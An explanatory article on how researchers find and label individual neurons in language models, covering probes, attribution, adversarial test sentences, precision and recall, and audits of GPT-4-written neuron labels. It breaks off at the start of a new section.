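In a gated model, a large negative score is as interesting as a large positive one.

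This score would also pick out neurons that respond to any text about people. A second set of pairs can remove most of them by leaving out the count, as in "The nurses came in. It was Tuesday" and "The parcels came in. It was Tuesday". Suppose a neuron's average activation is 4 after nurses and 1 after parcels, at both "twelve" and "Tuesday". The difference is 3 in both cases, so the neuron responds to people whether or not they are counted. A neuron with a difference of 3 at "twelve" and 0 at "Tuesday" is a much better candidate.

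This method is quick and answers a specific question, but it can only find concepts the researcher thought of. It also makes chance matches very likely, because it compares every neuron in the model at once.

### How many pairs it takes to rule out luck

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with people or counting, and is equally likely to activate more strongly on either side of a pair. Its chance of being higher on the people side in all of 10 independent pairs is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If every neuron in the model were like this, an average of 448 would still get a perfect score. With 20 pairs, the average falls to about 0.4.

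Twenty pairs may therefore seem enough, but real concept neurons are seldom perfect, and allowing even a few misses lets many more unrelated neurons through:

| Pairs | Expected lucky neurons with no misses | With at most one miss | With at most three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 448 | 4,928 | 78,848 |
| 15 | 14 | 224 | 8,064 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 9 | 591 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 2 |

These figures count only neurons whose activation is higher on the people side. They double if the researcher also accepts neurons that are lower on that side, as makes sense in a gated model.

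The solution is to keep some pairs out of the search and use them only to check the candidates. An unrelated neuron that got 17 of the first 20 pairs right will on average get 10 of the next 20 right, and its chance of getting at least 17 again is about 0.13%. On average, fewer than one of the 591 lucky neurons in the table would pass this second test.

Searching with 40 pairs from the start could be just as strict if the researcher fixed every choice in advance. In practice, researchers rewrite sentences, try different tokens and adjust the cut-off after seeing the results. Each change makes it more likely that a neuron passes by chance, so only pairs that weren't used to make those choices give a fair test.

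The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. "Twelve nurses" and "thirty nurses", each matched with parcels, count as little more than one pair, because a neuron for hospital vocabulary would probably separate the sentences in both. The held-out pairs should therefore use new nouns, new verbs and different sentence structures. Even then, they only protect against a neuron passing by chance. If all the sentences about people also mention things that are alive, a neuron for living things will pass however many pairs are used.

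### Fitting a sparse probe

A sparse probe takes the search a step further by asking how well a few neurons can predict the concept together. It is a classifier that can use only k neurons:

```
probability of the concept = sigmoid(b + c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ)
```

The a's are activations, and fitting the probe sets the constant b and the weights c. When k = 1, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron's activation.

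The method in this form comes from Gurnee and colleagues. Their 100 or so properties came from ten collections, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. In each layer they first kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, then fitted probes to these and scored them on held-out data. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
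```

A probe with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. The table shows the average F1 for the best layer, across all properties and models:

| k | Neurons with the largest mean difference | Neurons from an optimal search | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.755 |

There is little reason to begin with anything more complex than ranking single neurons by mean difference. Adding seven more neurons to the best one improves the score by only about 0.06 on average. Ranking also does nearly as well as the optimal search, and it took 0.3 seconds, while the search took 53 and often hit its one-minute limit.

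The random column shows that eight neurons chosen at random reach an F1 of 0.755, so an eight-neuron probe that scores 0.75 is no better than random selection. All the scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same held-out data they used to calculate the reported scores.

Some concepts can't be narrowed down to a few neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that distinguished false statements from true ones, probes that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. The researchers suspect that the large probe detected a general reaction to unexpected text rather than falsehood.

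If a probe works with several neurons but not with one, the concept might be in superposition, or it might be a combination of simpler concepts that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Similarly, if one neuron responds to numbers and another to people, a two-neuron probe could predict counts of people well by requiring both to be active, even though the model has no neuron for counts of people.

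A high score from one neuron can also mislead if the comparison text is too easy to tell apart from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. They had compared titles with other tokens from the papers, very few of which were in section headings. When they counted all the neuron's firings, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section headings. A better label would have been "titles of any kind".

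Well-matched comparison text can show that a neuron distinguishes a concept from similar text, but not what else the neuron responds to. To find neurons for "social security", researchers compared the phrase with others that begin with "social" or end in "security", and they did the same for 20 other compounds. Many individual neurons separated a compound from these similar phrases almost perfectly, but also fired on many unrelated phrases in a wider corpus. The next step with any candidate found this way is therefore to check what it fires on across a general corpus.

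The evidence for the French-text neuron was stronger. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and looked for neurons whose averages distinguished the French passages. An average can't show whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so they also recorded the neuron's activation on every token. It fired on French tokens in general and, outside French text, on some French names and other words strongly associated with France.

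Setting the French neuron to zero everywhere in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. In a large model, such a small increase may mean only that other neurons serve much the same function. The French neuron in the small model is one of the better-supported concept neurons because the evidence covers both when it fires and how removing it affects the model's predictions.

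Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose activations predicted a person's sex and occupation and whether the person was alive. Removing any one of these neurons had very little effect on the model's answers about these facts. Perhaps other neurons carried the same information, or the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons only responded to it. A probe can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only what a neuron's activation predicts.

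### Starting from a behaviour

Attribution starts from an output and gives each neuron a share of the credit for it. The direct method is to remove neurons one at a time, but this would take 458,752 runs of Llama 3.1 8B for each sentence. Gradient-based methods estimate all the shares at once. Here, a gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly.

Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP. For the choice of verb after "The parents", it works like this:

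1. Choose a number that measures the behaviour. Here it is the score the model gives "are" minus the score it gives "is", before it turns its scores into probabilities.
2. Run the model on "The parents" and on "The parent", and record every neuron's activation in both.
3. Simplify the model for the purpose of calculating slopes. Three parts keep the values they had on this sentence: the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the sigmoid inside SiLU.
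4. Halve the slopes that pass through the multiplication in each gated neuron.
5. Work backwards from the output to get a slope for every neuron in a single pass.
6. Multiply each neuron's slope by the difference between its two activations, and average the result over many pairs of sentences.

The halving in step 4 prevents double counting. The neuron from the first section has a gate input of 2, an up input of 3 and an activation of about 5.3. Counting each input's effect on the product separately would give both inputs a share of 5.3, for a total of 10.6. Halving both shares brings the total back to 5.3.

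As an example of step 6, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and its slope is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5, so the method attributes half a point of the preference for "are" to the neuron. Without a matching sentence, the method multiplies the slope by the whole activation, giving 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

These scores are estimates, because the simplified model is accurate only near the sentence in question. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the chosen neurons in the original Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of each for choosing neurons and 40 held-out pairs for testing. In this test, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to choose the right verb. RelP did better in nearly every comparison than integrated gradients, an older method that needed ten backward passes in their set-up.

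The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Attention also worked normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are nearly all the task needs from the MLP layers, but they don't perform it alone.

This method has the advantage of finding neurons the model uses, whether or not anyone would have thought of the concept. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", the top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly middle-layer neurons for whether the noun was singular or plural. The top neurons at "cars", just before the verb, were mostly late-layer neurons for the form of the verb. One of the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" was neuron 4140 in layer 17. The researchers concluded from its strongest texts that its positive activations respond to plural nouns in several languages. The machine-written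 label for those activations mentions qualities and categories. The plural suffix appears only in the label for the negative activations, so a search for "plural" would have led to the wrong sign.

The method also gives credit to neurons that carry little information about the task. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the results for every dataset, at many positions. One way to spot such neurons is to group the examples by the property of interest and check whether a neuron's credit differs between the groups. For addition problems, the researchers looked for neurons that got more credit when the answer ended in a particular digit.

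Searching for people-counting neurons this way would require an output that depends on whether people are being counted, and the choice between "whom" and "which" might work. The next word should be "whom" after "There were twelve nurses, all of" and "which" after "There were twelve parcels, all of". Many of the neurons identified would presumably respond to people in general, so the search would also need a comparison without a number, such as "There were some nurses, all of". Nobody appears to have tried this.

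A cruder approach is to change each neuron directly in turn and see what the model does. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* does this for all 442,368 neurons in that model, adding each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, once forwards and once in reverse, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For instance, pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 made it claim to be a smallpox virus.

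This kind of search can find neurons with striking effects, but it is weak evidence about what they normally do. The search added a vector up to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, which is presumably far more than one neuron would usually add. It also used a single question and did not examine what makes the neurons fire. Some results depended on technical details such as how the prompts were batched. Of 580 clear cases repeated with three different batchings, 536 gave the same result.

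Attribution has already produced one lead for people counting, apparently by accident. Neuron 3064 in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B was among those that got credit at "cars", and the label for its negative activations begins "activating tokens mention counts of 'sisters'". A machine wrote this label for the Instruct version of the model, while the attribution used the base version, and the neuron's score doesn't show whether its activation was positive or negative. The neuron might respond to counts of people, to family members, or only to the word "sisters". Testing it on a few new sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

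## How to test a label with sentences written to break it

A neuron's label starts as a guess about what makes it fire, supported only by the text that suggested it. Testing the label takes new sentences, chosen because it might fail on them. The people-counting neuron of 2022 is a good example because its label is definite: the neuron fires on numbers "when and only when" they count people. Outsiders can't run its model, so the test sentences and activation figures here are illustrations, not measurements. The same sentences would also work on a neuron in a model anyone can run, such as the Llama neuron whose label mentions counts of "sisters".

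### Two claims in one label

Testing a label's recall and precision takes different material. A researcher tests recall, whether the neuron fires when the text gives a count of people, by writing many different counts and seeing how many make it fire. Precision is whether the neuron fires only when the text gives such a count. To test it, the researcher collects the neuron's firings from ordinary text and checks how many are on counts of people. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used two test sets of this kind to audit machine-written labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

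A label that is too broad fails on recall, and one that is too narrow fails on precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The last column of the table divides the pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire by the pictures that do either:

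| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking precision alone won't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and checking recall alone won't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Similarly, if the people-counting neuron responds only to counts of soldiers, its published label has perfect precision but poor recall. If it responds to counts of anything alive, the reverse is true.

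(Anyone comparing papers should check the definitions. Oikarinen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which gives the names their meaning here.)

A label can be too narrow or too broad for a neuron. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 8 that fired on all the passive verbs in their data, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so the label "passive verb" has high recall and low precision. A neuron in layer 9 fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so "verb" has high precision and lower recall. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there may be no short label that fits either exactly.

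*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) argues that work on labels has mostly checked recall and neglected precision, so a label can seem accurate even if the neuron often fires when the concept is absent. For the people-counting neuron, recall is the unchecked measure, because the published figure shows only cases where the neuron fired and leaves out any it missed. Whether precision or recall goes unchecked depends on how the researcher gathered the evidence.

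### Rival labels for the same texts

Suppose the neuron fires most strongly on the numbers in "ten passengers died", "twenty soldiers were wounded" and "fifty miners were killed", all from news reports. The label "numbers that count people" fits all three. So do "numbers before plural nouns", "numbers in casualty reports", "numbers that are the subject of a sentence" and "small round numbers". More reports like these would not help the researcher choose between the labels, because all five would fit them too. The researcher needs sentences that fit some of the labels but not others.

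Each test sentence should stop at the number, since nothing after it can affect the activation there. This also means that a neuron can't literally detect a number before a plural noun, only a number after which a plural noun is likely. The words in brackets show how each sentence would probably go on:

| Text up to the number | Counts people | Plural noun likely next | Casualty report | Subject | Small round number |
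|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coach overturned. Of the passengers, three (were injured) | fires | silent | fires | fires | silent |
| She was tried by a jury of twelve | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| After the auditions, the choir had 37 (members) | fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| The vet unlocked the kennels and let out three (dogs) | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent |
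| The crash killed the driver and wrecked ten (parked cars) | silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| The man who died in the fire was 40 (years old) | silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| The choir first sang here on May 20 | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Of the parcels, twenty (were damp) | silent | silent | silent | fires | fires |

Every column is different, so the pattern of firings can distinguish these labels. The jury sentence is the most useful single row because only the people-counting label predicts a firing there. The age and date rows test whether the neuron responds to any number in text about people. A harder version of the same check would be "The nurses opened the parcels and counted twelve", which mentions people but counts parcels.

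One sentence per row is too few for a usable test set, which would have a dozen or more of each kind, with different nouns and constructions. It also helps to write down the predictions before running the model, and to have somebody who hasn't seen any activations decide which sentences contain a count of people. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a surprising firing on "of the finalists, three" by deciding that the finalists might have been songs.

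Other sentences test where the concept ends. If the published label is right, the neuron should stay silent on the sentence about dogs, but if "counts of living things" is right, it should fire. "The robots rolled in. I counted three" tests whether the neuron responds only to living things or also to other things that move or act by themselves. The result for "Of the companies that made an offer, three" is harder to interpret. Companies are made of people and do things that people do, such as sue and apologise, so a neuron that fires on companies but not on dogs might respond to parties in a news story. If the neuron fires on any of these sentences, that would count against "only when", but it would also suggest a better label.

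According to its caption, the neuron fires on both numerals and number words, so "a jury of 12" should activate it about as strongly as "a jury of twelve". If only the numeral does, the label is too broad. The caption doesn't cover other languages. If the neuron doesn't fire on the French "un jury de douze", the label should be narrowed to counts of people in English text. If it does fire, that is fairly good evidence that it tracks something more abstract than a set of English phrases.

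### Changing one token at a time

Nanda advises newcomers to try to falsify the label, which can be too broad or too narrow. A researcher may think that a neuron responds to cutlery when it responds only to forks. Or, because most of the fiction in the data happened to be romance, the researcher may think that it responds to romance novels when it responds to fiction in general. To catch both errors, researchers can test the neuron on varied examples, some more specific than the label and some more general.

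He also suggests taking a passage that makes the neuron fire and altering it piece by piece. The researcher can replace each token in turn with a random one, insert stray tokens, swap important words for synonyms or opposites, or cut the passage from the front until the neuron stops firing. For the overturned coach, the results might look like this:

| Change | Activation at the number |
|---|---|
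| None | 4.0 |
| "passengers" becomes "parcels" | 0.3 |
| "overturned" becomes "arrived" | 3.8 |
| "three" becomes "twenty" | 4.1 |
| Only "Of the passengers, three" remains | 3.7 |

These figures would support the people-counting label over the casualty and round-number labels, at least for this sentence. They would also count against "numbers as subjects", because the activation almost disappears when the text is about parcels, even though "three" is still the subject. But the number is the subject in every version, so the neuron might still respond to a count of people only when it is the subject.

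Changing whole words can still fail to show exactly what a neuron depends on. Nanda imagines a neuron that fires on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", which a model splits into "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". The neuron might need only "E", "iff" and " Tower", and ignore "el". Deleting whole words wouldn't reveal this. The neuron would stop firing without "Eiffel" or "Tower" and keep firing without the text before the phrase, so it would look like an Eiffel Tower neuron. Nanda concedes that this difference hardly matters, but says that similar subtleties can underlie bigger differences.

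Changing one token at a time can also wrongly suggest that no token matters. If a passage mentions nurses, doctors and a ward full of patients, replacing "nurses" alone may leave the activation unchanged because the other words still establish that people are being counted. When single changes do nothing, the researcher should change several tokens together.

Tokenization causes errors that are harder to notice. A small edit can change how the model splits the text, which moves the number to a different position or breaks it up. A name that is one token after a space may be two at the start of a line, where "Claire" becomes "Cl" and "aire". "Twelve" and " twelve" can differ in the same way, and some models split every numeral into digits. Nanda avoids these errors by splitting the passage into tokens first, editing the list of tokens, and checking that each replacement is still a single token.

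When a number is longer than one token, the researcher has to decide in advance where to read the activation. Taking the highest activation over all the tokens gives the neuron several chances to fire on "1,250" and only one on "12", which could make it seem to prefer large crowds.

### Having a language model write the counterexamples

A language model can write test cases meant to break a label much faster than a person can. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one to test sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. The procedure would be the same for neurons.

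They first inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidate features. Those figures include small effects. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect. The equivalent test for people-counting would be to insert "crew" and "jury" into a passage about prices and see whether the neuron starts firing on the prices.

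For features that passed, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a label and then tried to find counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and it reworded passages of reasoning to keep the meaning but remove the activation. A false positive had to reach at least half of the feature's strongest activation on the reasoning samples, and a false negative had to stay below 5% of it. All 248 features tested failed. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

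These standards for a counterexample are strict, so the failures are hard to dismiss. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had found three false alarms and three misses. Those are enough to refute "when and only when", but they don't show how often the label is wrong in ordinary text. A label that is right 95% of the time could fail in the same way. "Reasoning" is also a much vaguer concept than a count of people, so a neuron for a count of people might well match its label better.

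In the workflow from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent by default generates 24 test cases, divided into positive, negative, edge and adversarial ones, and aims for 80% accuracy, so a label passes with 20 right. If there were six cases of each kind, a label could fail four of the six adversarial ones and still pass, so it is worth checking the accuracy for each kind, which the workflow also reports. The sample is also small. With 20 of 24 right, the usual 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 64% to 93%.

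Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests made of generated text also favour labels that are too narrow. For example, a neuron labelled "counts of soldiers" might fire on ten generated sentences that count soldiers and stay silent on ten about weather and prices. The label passes, although the neuron would also have fired on sentences that count nurses. Some of the negative cases therefore have to come from just outside the label, and the easiest way to find them is to look at what the neuron fires on in a general corpus.

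### How often the label is wrong in ordinary text

Rare cases are informative, so a written test set contains many of them. It therefore can't show what share of the neuron's firings on ordinary text fit the label. Suppose the neuron fires on 80% of numbers that count people and 2% of other numbers. On a test with 500 of each, it fires correctly 400 times and wrongly 10 times, so its precision is 400/410, or 98%.

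In ordinary text, most numbers don't count people. Say a million tokens contain 1,500 numbers that do and 8,500 that don't. The neuron now fires 1,200 times correctly and 170 times wrongly, and the precision among numbers is 88%. The other 990,000 tokens aren't numbers at all. If the neuron fires on just one in a thousand of them, that adds 990 false alarms:

```
precision = 1,200 / (1,200 + 170 + 990) = 51%
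```

The neuron is the same for all three figures, and its recall is always 80%. The same effect appears in a real neuron for paper titles that Gurnee and colleagues found. It had an excellent score on the test data, but fewer than half of its firings were on titles.

A hand-written test would almost certainly miss a low rate of false alarms. If a neuron stays silent on 50 sentences that shouldn't make it fire, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tokens that shouldn't make it fire and don't, which ordinary text easily supplies. Labelling 200 firings drawn at random is enough to measure precision. To measure recall, the researcher can label a random sample of numbers and check what fraction of those that count people made the neuron fire.

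Rare concepts also make some common scores useless. In the million-token example, the neuron makes 1,460 mistakes, including the 300 counts of people that it misses, so its accuracy is 99.85%. A neuron that never fired would make 1,500 mistakes and also be 99.85% accurate. F1 at least reflects the false alarms, since it is 0.88 on the balanced test, 0.84 among numbers and 0.62 over all tokens.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label by damaging correct labels. They either removed half of the examples marked as fitting the concept or doubled the number marked by adding others at random, then checked whether the score fell. Only five scores reliably fell: F1, the overlap measure in the pet example, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both tests. Passing both is a minimum requirement, since a score that falls after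 random damage might not fall after a subtler error.

### Where to draw the line for firing

All of these figures assume an agreed level at which the neuron counts as firing. Moving that level changes every one of them. In this illustration, the middle row is the neuron from the example above:

| Firing means an activation above | Recall | Fires on other numbers | Fires on other tokens | Precision, balanced test | Precision, all numbers | Precision, all tokens |
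|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% | 1% | 90% | 63% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 0.1% | 98% | 88% | 51% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

With a low threshold, the neuron fires almost every time the concept is present, and with a high one, it fires almost only when the concept is present. A researcher who used a different threshold for each could make both "when" and "only when" look true. The researcher should therefore measure precision and recall at the same threshold, choosing it on one set of sentences and reporting results on another. A precision-recall curve is better still because it shows both measures at many thresholds.

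A display of strongest firings in effect uses a very high threshold, so it says most about the bottom row of the table.

### The standard set by the curve detectors

The most thorough test of a neuron label is still the work on curve detectors, ten neurons in an image model called InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, list seven lines of evidence for them and recommend the list as a general toolkit. Most of it carries over to text:

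| Evidence for the curve detectors | Counterpart for the people-counting neuron |
|---|---|
| Adjusting an image to make the neuron fire harder produces curves | Searching for token changes that raise the activation, and seeing whether they lead to counts of people |
| Images that fire it strongly show curves, and weaker ones show poorer curves | Sampling texts at every level of activation |
| It responds as expected to drawn curves | Writing test sentences |
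| As an image rotates, the neuron stops firing and the one for the next angle starts | Changing what the text counts, and looking for related neurons that take over |
| The weights leading into it form a readable method for detecting curves | Tracing which earlier components supply "number" and "people" |
| Later neurons use it to detect circles and spirals | Finding what later neurons do with its output |
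| Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like it | Building a substitute by hand |

The published evidence for the people-counting neuron covers part of the second row.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) also separates three claims that a short label combines. Causality means the neuron responds to curves and not to something that tends to occur with them. Generality means it responds to curves of many sizes and colours, and purity means it has no meaningful second function. Generality is close to saying that the neuron fires when there is a curve, and purity to saying that it fires only when there is one. Causality is an extra requirement, because a mislabelled neuron for numbers in casualty reports could still score well on precision and recall in a corpus of accident news.

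Many of the images that most strongly activated one of the curve neurons were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues traced the firing to the curved edges in each image. Cammarata then took more than 800 images from every level of activation and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

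Another rival explanation was that the neurons respond to any shape at the right angle. The researchers drew corners and gradually rounded them into arcs, and the strongest response rose as the shapes became rounder. A neuron for counts of people could be tested with a similar series of sentences that count parcels, then robots, then dogs, then nurses, although nobody can measure these steps as exactly.

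Even this study doesn't include a precision-recall curve, because clear curves are so rare in images that labelling mistakes would have dominated the recall figure. In the million-token example, if a person or a program wrongly marks one in a thousand of the 990,000 other tokens as a count of people, 990 false counts are added to the 1,500 real ones, and the measured recall falls from 80% to 48%. *Curve Detectors* instead weights each firing by its strength, on the grounds that strong firings affect the rest of the network more. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found subtle curves in many of the images that had been sorted by hand as having none.

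As their last line of evidence in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial network by hand from what they had learned about the weights. Its curve neurons respond much like those in the trained network across a range of sizes and angles. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account of how the neurons work would probably have produced neurons that responded differently.

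Olah and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They still claim only that any trigger other than curves must be rare or weak.

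## How models write labels for neurons, and how the labels are scored

Researchers spent months studying just ten curve detectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, too many to study that way, so language models write almost all the labels in public collections by reading a few texts for each neuron and guessing what it responds to. Another language model usually helps score each label. How to interpret a score of 0.8 depends on which text the score covers and which mistakes lower it.

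### The first 307,200 labels

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit the idea to Nick Cammarata, whose 2026 essay argues that neurons are cleaner than the field came to believe. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

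1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation beside each token, scaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a label.
3. Give the label and some further text, without activations, to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator. It predicts the activation at every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the label's score.

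A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they don't follow them at all. Suppose the neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have an average of 2, and the calculation uses each number's distance from that average:

```
true:       −2, −2, 6, −2,  0
predicted:  −2, −2, 8, −2, −2

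sum of products          = 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60
sum of squares, true      = 48
sum of squares, predicted = 80

correlation = 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97
```

The score is nearly perfect although the label missed one of the neuron's two firings. Other predictions for the same five tokens show which mistakes matter:

| Predicted activations | Mistake | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Misses the weak firing | 0.97 |
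| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | Also gets the strength of the other firing wrong | 0.97 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0, 0 | Misses the weak firing and adds a false one | 0.53 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | Misses the strong firing | 0 |

So the score depends mostly on the strongest firings. Predicting a firing that doesn't happen also lowers the score, but the simulator can only make that mistake if the test text contains something that fits the label and doesn't make the neuron fire.

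In a short announcement under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team tried models larger than GPT-2 XL. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its label helped somewhat.

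A low score is hard to interpret, because the label might be wrong, the simulator might be bad at applying it, or the neuron might have no short description. One experiment suggests that the simulator wasn't the only problem. In layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the layer's activations and adjusted them step by step to raise their scores, reaching an average of 0.718. The comparison with neurons is unfair, since the researchers optimised the directions for the score itself, but the result shows that GPT-4 could write and apply a high-scoring label when there was something easy to describe.

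The team also had a better score that it could seldom afford. Ablation scoring puts the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

```
ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations)
                     / (shift with the neuron fixed at its average)
```

If fixing the neuron at its average activation shifts the output probabilities by 0.10 and using the simulated activations shifts them by 0.02, the score is 0.8. A missed firing lowers the score only to the extent that it changes the output. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute for this measure and mostly used that.

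### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring labels were as accurate as their scores suggested. Roughly 1,700 labels, the top 0.6% of the collection, had scores of at least 0.8. The researchers chose 300 of these at random and wrote two sets of test sentences for each.

To test whether a neuron fires whenever its label fits, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. They checked these sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and discarded the rest. They also tested whether the neuron fires only when the label fits, by searching a large corpus for phrases that made it fire and asking GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label.

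Even with the best labels available, a neuron fired on an average of 64% of the phrases that fit its label, and only 50% of the phrases it fired on fit the label. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall. The neuron for days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", the one for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not 2003, and the one for colour words missed "magenta". The labels were still better than random ones, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random.

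The audit counted any activation above zero as a firing. This may make the 50% look worse than it is, because GPT-4 had written the labels from strong firings, and many of the firings they didn't explain may have been weak. The 64% is stronger evidence against the labels, because counting weak firings as successes can only raise it.

Within the sample, a label's original score had a correlation of −0.1 with its F1. The correlation would be expected to be somewhat weak because every label in the sample had an original score between 0.8 and 1. Still, a researcher choosing between a label at 0.82 and one at 0.95 could not have used those scores to tell which had the higher F1.

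These results are mostly due to the ten excerpts used for scoring, five with the neuron's strongest firings and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will contain it. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on "2001". No measure could reveal the error from such excerpts, so the problem isn't really correlation, which passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

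The other half of the audit tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their labels. For example, one can run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps for groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres.

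Changing neurons with high-scoring labels for the concept altered the answers about as often as changing neurons picked at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Ignoring the labels and picking neurons that fired strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single one was enough. Somebody looking for people-counting neurons would therefore do better to use a dozen well-matched sentences than to search a label database for the word "people".

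Some of the labels were also too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of all the labels in the collection contained "related to". One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not cover lasagne. Another was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", and it is unclear whether firing on 1994 would count against it. Neuronpedia's label for the people-counting feature in Gemma 2 2B has the same problem, since a hospital's budget is also a quantity "related to groups of people".

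### Labels that leave out the condition

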